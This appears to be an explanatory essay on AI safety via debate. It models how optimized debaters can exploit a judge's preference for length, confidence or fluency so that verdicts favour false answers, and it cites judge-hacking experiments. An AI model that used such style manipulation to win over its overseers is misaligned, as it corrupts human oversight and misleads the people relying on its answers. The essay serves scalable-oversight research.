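# How optimizing debaters can turn a truth-independent judge bias into a truth-correlated one

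## Debate, its judge and the question of equal exploitation

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two AI systems argue about the answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, in the hope that after enough rounds both systems learn that telling the truth wins. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than the people or models checking their work.

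In debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true thing. Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge cannot compare every destination, but can check a claim about passports. The design relies on strong debaters to narrow a large dispute to a claim the judge can check.

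In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a recent form of the game. One debater writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the other criticises it, and a smaller model judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The same network plays both roles, which is called self-play, and training updates the network but not the judge. Irving and colleagues recommended self-play because it keeps the debaters equally strong. A debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent could not refute.

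If the judge picks Alice with probability p, Alice receives p and Bob receives 1 − p, so the truth affects their rewards only by affecting the judge. The case for debate therefore depends on how debaters behave in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters in every equilibrium will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) formalize this hope in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. When a yes-or-no question has a debate protocol of the kind they define, the debater arguing for the correct answer always has the larger expected reward. But their judge is a procedure that carries out its checks exactly as written.

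Human judges and language models have biases that debaters can learn to exploit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for this failure, in which debaters win because of the judge's errors instead of by being right.

Two debaters who face the same judge may not be equally able to exploit its biases. If the judge likes long speeches, both can make them, and self-play gives them the same skill at it. But a debater willing to say anything may have more ways to use a judge's weakness than one that will say only what it believes. Irving and colleagues saw an early form of this problem in belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe. They expected optimal debaters to try to reduce or amplify this bias, which would help if reducing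 it is easier than amplifying it, and hurt otherwise. A year later, Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a formal model of debate and left the biased judge to future research.

### Three ways for a judge to go wrong

Anthropic's Alignment Science team, in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), separates noisy supervision from supervision with systematic errors. A capable model can learn the systematic errors and exploit them by giving flawed answers that the supervisor will mark as correct. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that a debate protocol can overcome noise by consulting the human often enough, but can avoid a systematic error only by asking different questions.

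A debate judge's systematic preference need not favour falsehood. Suppose that in 100 hypothetical debates, one debater defends answer A and the other defends answer B. A is true in 50 debates and B in the other 50. In 60 debates, 30 where A is true and 30 where B is true, the judge follows the evidence and gets the answer right. The examples that follow differ only in how the judge decides the other 40.

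Start with random error. The judge tosses a coin in those 40 debates.

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A true (50 debates) | 40 | 10 |
| B true (50 debates) | 10 | 40 |

Twenty verdicts are wrong, and neither debater can do anything to influence the coin.

A judge with a truth-independent bias prefers a certain style equally strongly whichever side uses it. For example, the judge might settle the same 40 debates by picking the longer speech, and each side might happen to speak longer in half of them.

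| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A true, A's speech longer (25) | 25 | 0 |
| A true, B's speech longer (25) | 15 | 10 |
| B true, A's speech longer (25) | 10 | 15 |
| B true, B's speech longer (25) | 0 | 25 |

This judge also gets twenty verdicts wrong, just as the coin-tosser did, so the totals alone don't distinguish them. But all the errors now fall in debates where the defender of the false answer spoke longer, and a debater can choose to speak longer.

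For truth-correlated error, keep this judge exactly as it is and let the defender of the false answer speak longer every time.

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A true, B's speech longer (50) | 30 | 20 |
| B true, A's speech longer (50) | 20 | 30 |

The judge now gets 40 verdicts wrong, because every verdict decided by length goes to the false answer. Yet it favors length as much as before, and equally from both debaters. A truth-independent bias in an unchanged judge can therefore produce truth-correlated error in the verdicts, which is a pattern of mistakes that depends on which answer is true and so benefits one side.

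With only two answers, every wrong verdict is a win for the false one, so a count of errors cannot show that a bias favours falsehood. The relevant measure is how many of the verdicts decided by style go to each side. These split 20 to 20 with the coin and when length is evenly spread, but in the last table all 40 go to the false answer.

Irving and colleagues saw a similar effect in their first experiment. Two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, to an image classifier that could not see the rest. When the six pixels were random, the classifier's mistakes were scattered across the digits. When the debaters searched for the best pixels for their side, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules were probably to blame. Debaters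 could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the defender of the true digit could not refute a false 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white. Even with this exploitable error, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% with debate.

### Length, confidence and fluency

Style, in what follows, is any feature of a speech that can move the judge without bearing on the answer. Three styles matter most.

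- Length: *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a verbosity bias of 0.547 in a small judge model, Qwen3-1.7B, when the test used a fixed string of harmless padding, and of roughly 0.13 in the stronger MiniMax models.
- Confidence: Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw a weak judge reject correct solutions after a critic had declared them inadequate in harsh, emphatic language.
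- Fluency: if two speeches contain the same facts and a judge prefers the one with smoother sentences, fluency has moved the verdict.

Experimenters already limit argument length because it can sway the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, limited debaters to 150 words per argument, partly to contain their AI judges' verbosity bias. Kenton and colleagues also set word limits, after a critic without one wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every debate.

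A commitment to truthfulness would probably not limit all three styles to the same degree, because they differ in how close they come to making a claim. A speaker can pad a speech with true sentences, and speaking fluently involves no claim. But a speaker who says "I am certain" makes a claim about their own belief, and that claim may be false.

### Two meanings of "honest debater"

Researchers use "honest debater" for two different things, and a good deal depends on which one they have in mind.

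Sometimes the phrase means the debater whose answer is correct. In the digit experiment, Irving and colleagues called one player honest and the other a liar, although neither could misreport a pixel and they differed only in the digit they defended. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines honesty as "outputting correct answers".

At other times, "honest" means that a debater follows a rule of conduct, saying only what it believes and stating its actual confidence. Such a debater can be mistaken and sincerely defend a false answer. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) combines the two meanings. Its honest debater defends the correct answer and also follows this rule throughout.

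Khan and colleagues assigned debaters correct or incorrect answers to reading-comprehension questions, under nearly identical prompts, and found them more persuasive when defending the correct ones. They took this to suggest that telling the truth is easier than lying. But they varied which side a model defended, and a model defending the correct answer was still free to exaggerate or bluff. The result is therefore evidence that having the right answer is an advantage, but much weaker evidence that arguing truthfully helps.

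Here, "true side" and "false side" mean the debaters defending the correct and the incorrect answer, whatever methods they use, and "truthful debater" means a debater that follows the rule of conduct. The original proposal has no fixed false side. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose their answers, and even choose the same one, so that neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign opposing answers so they can measure which side has the advantage.

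The two meanings would coincide if opponents exposed every lie and the judge punished every exposed lie. Lying would then lose from either side, and optimal debaters would be truthful. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave their judges different instructions because their debaters were not optimal. For instance, a dishonest debater may persuade the judge that the honest one has lied. But they expect a norm of penalising exposed lies to become more useful as debaters get stronger.

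### The argument in five steps

The worry about unequal exploitation can be set out as three premises and two conclusions, each of which raises its own question.

1. The judge rewards a style, whoever uses it. Is the preference really the same for both sides, and if it is, when does it cancel out?
2. Optimization pushes debaters to win. The optimization may be training, or it may be best-of-N, which means sampling N speeches and keeping the one that a judge or scoring model likes most. What do debaters do under this pressure once the judge has a weakness to find?
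3. Truthfulness limits how much of the style a debater can use. What exactly binds a truthful debater, and what does a lie cost the debater that tells it?
4. So the false side uses more of the style than the true side. Does it, for length? Does it, for confidence or fluency?
5. So the judge's errors come to favour false answers. How large must the difference in style be to outweigh the true side's evidence edge, the advantage it has with the judge when both sides use the same style?

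The argument depends on what "honest debater" means. If it means only the debater arguing the true side, the third premise does not apply. Two copies of one model, both trained purely to win, will use whatever style the judge rewards, and being right does not by itself stop a debater from padding or blustering. The fourth step then needs some other support, such as a rule of the game that happens to handicap one side, as the pixel rule did.

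If the phrase means a truthful debater, the third premise is close to true by definition for confidence, since a truthful debater may not claim more certainty than it has. But the next step, "the false side uses more", then follows only if the true side is truthful and the false side is not. Training debaters to win does nothing to ensure this and may well work against it. If truthful debaters win less often, the pressure in the second premise will tend to make both sides less truthful, and the difference in style will shrink. The argument therefore needs something that keeps the true side truthful while its opponent says whatever works, such as earlier training, an instruction, or a penalty applied more often to one side's lies than to the other's.

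## When a judge's bias cancels out

If both debaters can please a biased judge equally well, the bias ought not to matter. A simple model of the judge makes this argument exact and exposes its assumptions. Let P be the probability that the true side wins, and suppose that

P = σ(e + β(s_T − s_F)).

Here e is the evidence edge, and s_T and s_F are the amounts of style that the true side and the false side use. The strength of the judge's bias, β, is the weight the judge gives each extra unit of style. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to 0.5, large positive numbers to values close to 1, and large negative numbers to values close to 0.

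Economists use the same curve for other contests. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) proposed it for wars, election campaigns and lawsuits, with each party's chance of winning depending on the difference between the two parties' efforts. A party that makes no effort still has some chance. That seems right for debate too, since a judge may side with a terse debater who has the better evidence. Hirshleifer's formula has no term for who is right. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) later added one, making success in a lawsuit depend on the true degree of fault as well as on effort, and the evidence edge is the corresponding term for debate.

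### Why matched style drops out

Suppose the rules cap style, as a word limit does, and using more of it carries no penalty. More style always raises a debater's chance of winning, so both debaters use the maximum. Then s_T − s_F is zero, the bias term vanishes, and P = σ(e). With e = 1, the true side wins with probability 0.73 whether β is 0.1 or 10. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* proposed measuring how much one can alter the judge before a debate's winner changes. The style bias is one such alteration, and it can be arbitrarily large without affecting either side's chance of winning, as long as both use the same amount of style.

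The bias can cancel out even without a cap on style. Suppose style carries a penalty, perhaps in effort, that grows with each further unit. One more unit from the true side raises its chance of winning by about βP(1 − P). One more unit from the false side raises its own chance by the same amount, because the two chances sum to one. Hirshleifer calls this equality "possibly surprising", since it holds whatever effort each party makes, however far ahead one of them is. Each debater keeps adding style until the penalty for the next unit outweighs the gain. If both face the same penalties, they stop at the same amount, so being right doesn't lead the true side to use more or less style.

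The cancellation doesn't depend on the logistic curve. Equal efforts also cancel in the older model that Hirshleifer contrasts with it, in which success depends on the ratio of efforts.

A shared judge does not guarantee that both sides use the same amount of style, because the shape of the costs also matters. Suppose every unit of style costs the same and there is no cap. If both sides use the same positive amount and e is above zero, the false side is behind. For a debater who is behind, each extra unit is worth more than the one before, so if one more unit is just worth its cost, the next is worth more than its cost. The false side then wants to add more, so the matched amounts are not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, either neither side uses any style or at least one randomizes its amount. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* shows that in contests of this kind where the players value the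 prize differently, at most one player makes any effort unless noise is low. That result doesn't carry over directly, because the two debaters value the prize equally.

For the bias to cancel out, the two sides must also use equal amounts of style within each debate, not just on average. Take e = 1 and β = 1, and suppose the false side uses one more unit of style in half the debates and the true side uses one more in the other half. The true side wins with probability 0.50 in the first half and 0.88 in the second, which averages to 0.69, compared with 0.73 when style is equal in every debate. Accuracy falls even though both sides use the same amount of style overall, because a side that is already ahead gains less from a style advantage than it loses from an equal disadvantage.

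### What has to be equal

The cancellation argument requires that both sides have the same access to the style, give up the same amount to use it, and get the same effect on the judge from each unit of it. It also requires that using the style does not change the evidence.

If one debater has more access to the style the judge favors, or can produce it more easily, a style gap will usually open and the bias term stays in the formula. This doesn't always make the judge less accurate. If the true side ends up one unit ahead in style, with e = 1 and β = 0.5, its chance of winning rises from 0.73 to 0.82. If debaters defending true answers spoke more fluently because they had no invented story to keep straight, for example, a judge who liked fluency would be right more often than one who ignored it, though for a bad reason.

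Two debaters can also use the same amount of style and get different results from it. If each side has its own bias strength, the true side's chance of winning is P = σ(e + β_T s_T − β_F s_F). β_F might be larger than β_T on questions where the popular answer is wrong, if a confident tone impresses the judge more when it supports what they already think. Style then hurts the true side more as both debaters use more of it. With e = 1, β_T = 0.4 and β_F = 0.6, two units of style from each side lower the true side's chance to 0.65, and five units from each lower it to 0.50. This judge's bias is not truth-independent even before the debaters are optimized, but an experimenter who checked only that both debaters spoke equally confidently would not notice.

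The remaining assumption, that padding never weakens the evidence, is probably the least realistic for length. The formula makes this assumption by adding style to evidence, but actual judges have limited time and attention. Suppose each unit of padding, from either side, lowers the evidence edge by 0.1. If both sides use three units, the edge falls from 1 to 0.4 and the true side's chance of winning falls from 0.73 to 0.60. The judge then gets 40% of debates wrong instead of 27%, even though there is no style gap.

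The true side can't fix this by being brief. If β is 0.5, each unit of padding gains the true side 0.5 from the judge's bias and loses it 0.1 by burying evidence, so it does better to pad. The false side gains both amounts, 0.5 from the bias and 0.1 from the buried evidence. Padding that hides evidence therefore helps the false side more, even when the judge likes padding equally from both sides.

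Equal use of the style can reduce accuracy and unequal use can raise it, so "harmless only if equal" is wrong in both directions. A bias doesn't reduce accuracy when, in each debate, the style has the same persuasive effect for both sides and doesn't weaken the evidence. When the effects differ, accuracy rises if the true side gains more from the style and falls if the false side does. Even when the bias does no harm, the judge does only as well as the evidence edge allows. If the evidence available in the debate is misleading and e is −1, the true side wins 27% of the time with perfectly matched style.

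### Detective debates with human judges

Measuring how strongly a judge favors a style requires an experiment that varies the style and holds the evidence fixed. A win rate alone can't isolate the bias, because better arguments and more of the favored style both raise it. Early on, Khan and colleagues could not tell whether a new prompt had improved their debaters' arguments or had only produced the longer speeches their judge preferred.

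Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran such an experiment with human judges. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. For each story, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and each gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. Liu and colleagues first generated a plain version of each debate, then regenerated one side's argument and rebuttal in a manipulative style and left the other side's speeches unchanged. They applied four styles to each side in two variants, which produced 64 manipulated debates, or 68 debates including the four plain ones.

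The analysis covers 369 participants. Each read one debate, without seeing the original story, and picked the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. A correct answer earned a $0.50 bonus.

Participants chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used the manipulative style, and 49.7% of the time when the opponent used it. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the average shift towards the side using it. In the logistic model that Liu and colleagues fitted, which has the same form as the one above, one manipulation contributes 0.37, about a third as much as the evidence edge in the running example.

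The estimates for the separate styles are much less certain.

| Style | What the manipulated side did | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Added a second supporting reason, with its facts and an explanation | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one opening fact as the point of reference | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Put ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
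| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

All four effects point the same way, but none is statistically significant alone, and there is no evidence that they differ in size. Only 72 to 76 people judged each style. The experiment is good evidence that these techniques as a group influence human judges, but weak evidence about any one of them, including length.

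The cancellation argument depends on whether the shift is the same whichever side is right. Liu and colleagues don't report this, even in their appendices, but their totals allow an estimate. Suppose about half of the 297 people who read manipulated debates saw the style on the true side. Then they sided with the manipulated debater about 60% of the time when it was defending the truth and about 57% of the time when it wasn't. In the plain debates, participants picked the true side 51.4% of the time. So the style added between eight and nine points to either side's chances, as one would expect from a truth-independent bias. But the estimate is very loose. Only 72 people judged plain debates, and the margin of error on the difference between the two shifts is about 26 points, so the style could easily have helped one side much more than the other.

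Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 51.5% in the manipulated debates. Each side had the style equally often, so the gains and losses offset each other. A bias balanced this way normally lowers accuracy somewhat, but very little when the evidence edge is close to zero, as it was for these judges.

None of this tests cancellation within a debate, because no debate had a manipulative style on both sides. Even if one had, the two effects might not have matched. In the plain debates, participants chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Giving the first speaker a manipulative style didn't raise that figure (it was 66.9%), but giving one to the second speaker cut it to 49.7%. Taken at face value, manipulative styles helped only the second speaker. This may well be chance, because there were so few plain debates, but an unequal effect like this would keep matched styles from cancelling.

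Noticing the manipulation did not seem to make participants more accurate. After giving their verdicts, 88 participants, or 30% of those who read manipulated debates, correctly named the manipulated side. They had chosen that side less often than everyone else (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit (52% against 51%). This makes sense if the manipulated side was right about half the time, since distrusting it would then mean rejecting true answers about as often as false ones. The verdicts also came first, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. Nearly half of those who read plain debates also reported seeing biased behaviour.

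One of the stories, "The Diamond Necklace", illustrates how a vivid but irrelevant detail can displace evidence. The important clue is a set of marks that a guest's pointed heels left in the carpet. Of the participants who explained their verdicts on this story, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of those who were wrong had fixed on an innocent colonel's large coat pockets. One of them had read a debate in which the colonel's accuser gave the extra, verbose argument, and thought the pockets "provided a better opportunity than the indentations in the carpet". This is suggestive at most, because nobody assigned participants to notice the heel marks, and those who did may simply have been more careful readers.

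The 8.6 points also can't be used to predict what trained debaters would achieve, because they come only from manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge. Liu and colleagues had six language models judge the plain and manipulated versions of each debate. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. Manipulations without that screening might have less effect, while debaters trained directly against human judges might find something stronger.

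The debaters were also told not to invent facts or bring in outside evidence, which removed the main freedom that a false side might have. Even the verbosity condition changed the content of the argument, adding a relevant reason from the story that a sensible judge should give some weight. Liu and colleagues assigned the styles themselves and, as they point out, did not study whether models would learn such strategies through training. Their experiment supports the premise that judges reward certain styles whoever uses them, but it can't show which side would use them more.

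### Biased juries and competing evidence

The economics paper *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) makes a stronger version of the harmlessness argument. It models a civil trial in which both parties pay to gather evidence and show the jury only some of it. The jury is naive because it treats this selected evidence as a random sample, and biased because it starts with prior beliefs about the case. The jury still reaches the decision it would reach with full information, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence.

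In *Strategic behavior at trial*, Botelho (2001) explains the set-up with a coin. The defendant's liability is the coin's probability of landing heads, which both parties know but the jury doesn't. Each party pays a fixed price per toss. The plaintiff reports only heads and the defendant only tails, and the jury combines the reported tosses with its prior to estimate the probability.

Gong and McAfee, in *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules*, solve a simpler version without the prior, and their equations show where the result comes from. Let p be the probability of heads and c the cost of a toss, as a fraction of the money at stake. In equilibrium the plaintiff presents p²(1 − p)/c heads and the defendant presents p(1 − p)²/c tails, so the share of heads the jury sees is exactly p. If p is 0.75 and c is 0.01, the jury sees about 14 heads and 5 tails. Both parties spend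 the same amount, but the plaintiff needs an average of four-thirds of a toss to get a head, while the defendant needs four tosses to get a tail, so the party that the facts support gets three times as much evidence for the same money.

When we add the prior back, it acts like tosses that the jury believes it has already seen. If the jury starts with the equivalent of five imaginary heads, the plaintiff's best response is to present five fewer real ones, which returns the estimate to 0.75. If the jury starts with twenty imaginary heads, the plaintiff can't cut enough real ones to compensate, so it presents no evidence and the estimate settles at about 0.89. The bias therefore cancels out only if both parties are producing evidence.

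Whether a bias cancels out also depends on its form. Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, found that a different kind of jury bias generally does affect the outcome. Botelho describes theirs as multiplicative, whereas the original was additive. For example, a jury might count every head twice. The parties still present three heads for each tail, so the jury counts six heads to one tail and estimates 0.86. Neither party can gain by correcting this, so competition doesn't remove the bias. The equivalent in debate is a style that has more effect for one debater than for the other.

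The additive result is encouraging for debate only where debaters compete with evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi's parties can hide an unfavourable toss but can't make up a favourable one, so how easily each party can produce favourable evidence depends on the truth. Adding padding or a more confident tone needn't be any easier for the true side than for the false side, so competition in style can at best cancel out and leave the judge with whatever advantage in evidence already existed. The same would be true of evidence if both parties could forge tosses with the same small effort. Each would present as much as the other, and the jury would estimate 0.5 whatever the coin's true probability.

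## How unequal use of a bias makes errors favour falsehood

When the two sides use different amounts of style, the style terms in P = σ(e + β(s_T − s_F)) don't cancel, so the bias affects the result. The sum e + β(s_T − s_F) is the log-odds that the true side wins, ln(P/(1 − P)). When it is negative, the false side is more likely to win. Each unit by which the false side leads in style lowers the log-odds by β, so a large enough lead outweighs any evidence edge.

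### When the true side runs out of things to say

Suppose a judge favours longer arguments, with β = 0.5 for every hundred words, and the evidence edge is e = 1. Each debater may use up to 450 words. The false side uses all 450, but the true side has nothing more to say after 150, perhaps because it won't make things up.

The style gap is then 150 − 450 = −300 words, or −3 in units of a hundred words. Multiplying by β gives −1.5, and adding the evidence edge gives log-odds of −0.5, so the true side's chance of winning is σ(−0.5) = 0.38. With the same judge and evidence, that chance would have been 0.73 if both debaters had written 150 words or both had written 450.

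The verdict favours the false answer once the false side's lead in length exceeds e/β, because the bias then outweighs the true side's advantage in evidence. Here e/β is 1/0.5 = 2 units, or 200 words.

| False side's lead (words) | Log-odds | True side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 300 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 400 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

Above that threshold, adding judges makes the verdict less accurate. Suppose nine judges vote independently on each debate and the majority decides. If each judge votes for the true side with probability 0.73, the majority is right 93% of the time. If that probability is 0.38, the majority is right only 22% of the time. Crossing the threshold also reverses debaters' incentives if they choose which answer to defend, as in the original proposal. If the false answer gives a debater more to say, the debater does better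 with the true answer below the threshold and with the false one above it.

The threshold also shrinks with the evidence edge. If e is 0.2 instead of 1, a lead of 40 words is enough. So the verdict tips first on questions where the judge can make little of the evidence, which are the ones debate is supposed to help with. Liu and colleagues' detective debates with human judges were of this kind, partly because they deliberately chose as the culprit's rival the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had most often thought guilty. Their participants' 51.4% accuracy in plain debates corresponds to an e of about 0.06, and one manipulative style gave an advantage of about 0.37 on the same scale. Taken at face value, these figures imply that if only the false side had used such a style, participants would have been right about 42% of the time. Both estimates are loose, but they suggest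 that a small advantage in style can tip the verdict when the evidence edge is small.

### When style costs one side less

A debater may also be able to use more of a style but hold back because of drawbacks such as a length penalty in training, the risk that the opponent exposes an overstatement, or the effort of finding another sentence. Suppose that using s_i units of style lowers side i's net benefit by c_i·s_i²/2. Each further unit then lowers it by more than the last, and a small addition at s_i lowers it at a rate of c_i·s_i per unit.

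The true side wants to maximize P − c_T·s_T²/2, and the false side 1 − P − c_F·s_F²/2. As in the case where the bias cancels out, both gain βP(1 − P) from a little more style. Each side stops where that gain equals the cost of the next addition:

s_T = βP(1 − P)/c_T and s_F = βP(1 − P)/c_F.

The numerators are identical, so the style gap comes wholly from the difference in costs. Putting the two amounts back into the judge's formula gives

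ln(P/(1 − P)) = e − β²P(1 − P)(1/c_F − 1/c_T).

P appears on both sides of this equation, so the equilibrium is the value of P that satisfies it. With e = 1, β = 1, c_T = 1 and c_F = 0.2, the false side's penalty for using the style is a fifth of the true side's, and the equilibrium is P = 0.5. At that value, each side gains 0.25 from the next unit of style, so the true side uses 0.25 units and the false side uses 0.25/0.2 = 1.25. The gap is −1, so the log-odds are 1 − 1 = 0, which gives P = 0.5 again. The judge is then as likely to pick the false side as the true one, although the evidence still favours the truth as much as before.

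If the true side also had the lower cost of 0.2, both sides would use 0.98 units and P would return to 0.73. If only the true side had it, P would rise to 0.83, a gain of 0.10, compared with a loss of 0.23 when only the false side has it. The judge would therefore be right less often than with equal costs, even if each side had the advantage in half of all debates.

The strength of the bias appears in the equation as a square. A stronger bias makes the judge count any given gap more heavily, and it also gives both debaters more reason to use the style, which widens the gap. Keeping the same costs and evidence edge:

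| β | False side's lead in style | Loss in log-odds | True side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 1.23 | 1.72 | 0.33 |

The growth isn't exactly quadratic, because P(1 − P) also changes a little with how close the contest is. But halving the bias from 1 to 0.5 removes more than three quarters of the loss. When the amounts of style are fixed, as in the example with word limits, halving the bias removes only half. A mild bias may therefore do little harm even when costs are very unequal. The calculation may fail for biases much stronger than those in the table, because a debater who is behind might prefer one large increase in style to a series of small ones.

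The costs affect the outcome only through the difference between 1/c_F and 1/c_T. A style that costs the true side 0.25 and the false side 0.2 therefore does slightly more damage than one that costs them 5 and 1. The second style costs the true side five times as much as the false side, but both costs are high enough that neither side uses much of it. Equal progress by both debaters can also widen the difference. If practice halves both costs in the worked example, to 0.5 for the true side and 0.1 for the false side, P falls from 0.50 to 0.32. Self-play may improve both roles equally, and on this model that would not protect the true side.

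Several mild biases can also add up. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) models people who are scored on several features at once, and in equilibrium they distort each feature in proportion to their ability to distort it. If a debate judge has three separate biases of 0.5, each with costs of 1 and 0.2, the three losses add and P falls to 0.57. With only one of these biases P is 0.69, so an experimenter who tested each alone might dismiss all three.

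Unequal stakes have the same effect as unequal costs. A debater who cares five times as much about winning will use as much style as one whose costs are a fifth as high. *Asymmetric Stakes in Antitrust Litigation* (Hovenkamp and Salop, 2020) studies lawsuits in which a small firm accuses a dominant one of shutting it out. The dominant firm usually has much more money at risk, so it invests more in the case, and the plaintiff wins less often than it should. Debate avoids this asymmetry because the rewards p and 1 − p give both sides equal stakes, but a developer who penalized one side's losses more heavily would bring it back.

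### Does the result depend on the formula?

Economists have modelled the contest between truth and effort in court with somewhat different formulas, and the differences affect how far the result generalizes. Take Hirshleifer and Osborne's model of a lawsuit, with F for the defendant's degree of fault, and x and y for the efforts of the plaintiff and the defendant. In the notation of Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, the plaintiff's chance of winning is

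p = F·x^α / (F·x^α + (1 − F)·y^α),

where α is the returns to effort. If both parties make the same effort, p equals F. This is what Hirshleifer and Osborne mean by justice, a plaintiff whose success matches the defendant's fault.

Taking log-odds shows how close this is to the debate model:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(F/(1 − F)) + α(ln x − ln y).

The first term corresponds to the evidence edge, α to the judge's bias, and the logarithm of effort to style. Suppose F is 0.75 and α is 1. The plaintiff's chance of winning falls to 0.5 if the defendant makes three times the plaintiff's effort, and to 0.375 if the defendant makes five times the effort. If each unit of effort has a constant price and the stakes are equal, the parties' equilibrium efforts are inversely proportional to their prices, so a defendant who pays a fifth as much per unit makes five times the effort. Hirshleifer and Osborne found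 that whether a legal system achieves justice depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault. Here, α determines how much a difference in effort changes the outcome.

The central result therefore holds under the new formula too: equal efforts still cancel, and verdicts still shift toward the party in the wrong when effort is easier for it. But the damage now grows in proportion to α instead of α squared, and only the ratio of the two parties' difficulties matters. If effort becomes half as difficult for both, both make twice as much and p does not change. The warning about equal progress thus depends on how a judge responds to style. A judge who compares ratios finds 150 words against 50 as impressive as 450 against 150, whereas a judge who fits the logistic formula responds to the difference, which is three times as large in the second pair. An experimenter could tell these judges apart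 by lengthening both speeches in the same proportion.

Osório and Luppi object to the standard formula for another reason. Under that formula, a party who makes enough effort is almost sure to win, however bad its case, but they think that even unlimited argument may not be enough. In their model, part of every argument is unsound, and the opponent can use that part to support its own case. With constant returns and an unbiased court, the plaintiff's chance of winning is (a·x + (1 − b)·y)/(x + y), where a and b are the sound fractions of the plaintiff's and the defendant's arguments.

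Applied to debate, this limits how much the false side can gain by writing more. Suppose the true side's arguments are 90% sound and the false side's are 60% sound. The true side wins 65% of the time when both write the same amount, and 52.5% when it writes 150 words against 450. However long the false side goes on, the true side still wins at least 40% of the time, because the added text gives it more flaws to attack. The false side needs more than four times as many words to become the favourite. The model assumes that the false side pads with invented or careless claims, which its opponent can attack. If it pads with true but irrelevant sentences instead, its opponent has very little to attack, and the logistic formula is probably the better guide.

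### Why a test with random styles misses the problem

Adding the style to one speech at random and seeing who gains is a good way to measure β. It can't show whether the judge's bias favours falsehood, because the random assignment removes the connection between the judge's errors and the truth.

Let T be +1 when answer A is true and −1 when B is true, and let D be the amount of style in A's speech minus the amount in B's. The judge's log-odds of choosing A are eT + βD. If a coin toss decides who gets the style, D is independent of T. The bias then raises the true side's chances as often as it lowers them, however large β is.

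Optimized debaters don't choose their style by tossing a coin. In the worked example the false side is always one unit ahead, so D is −1 when A is true and +1 when B is true, or simply −T. The judge's log-odds become (e − β)T. With e = 1 and β = 1 that is zero, and the verdict no longer depends on the truth at all. The same judge produces all three rows of this table:

| How the debaters get their style | Average style gap | True side wins |
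|---|---|---|
| Both use the same amount | 0 | 0.73 |
| A coin toss gives one side an extra unit | 0 | 0.69 |
| Each side chooses, and the style costs the false side less | −1 | 0.50 |

In half the debates behind the second row, the false side is one unit ahead and the true side wins half the time, exactly as in the third row. In the other half, the true side is one unit ahead and wins 88% of the time, so averaging the two halves hides the lower win rate. The experimenter could therefore learn from the test how the judge would react to a gap, but not which gap to expect, because that depends on what the debaters would do if they were free to choose.

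The detective debates could mislead readers in this way. Liu and colleagues assigned each style to both sides equally often, so their balanced result does not show that the bias is harmless when debaters choose their own style.

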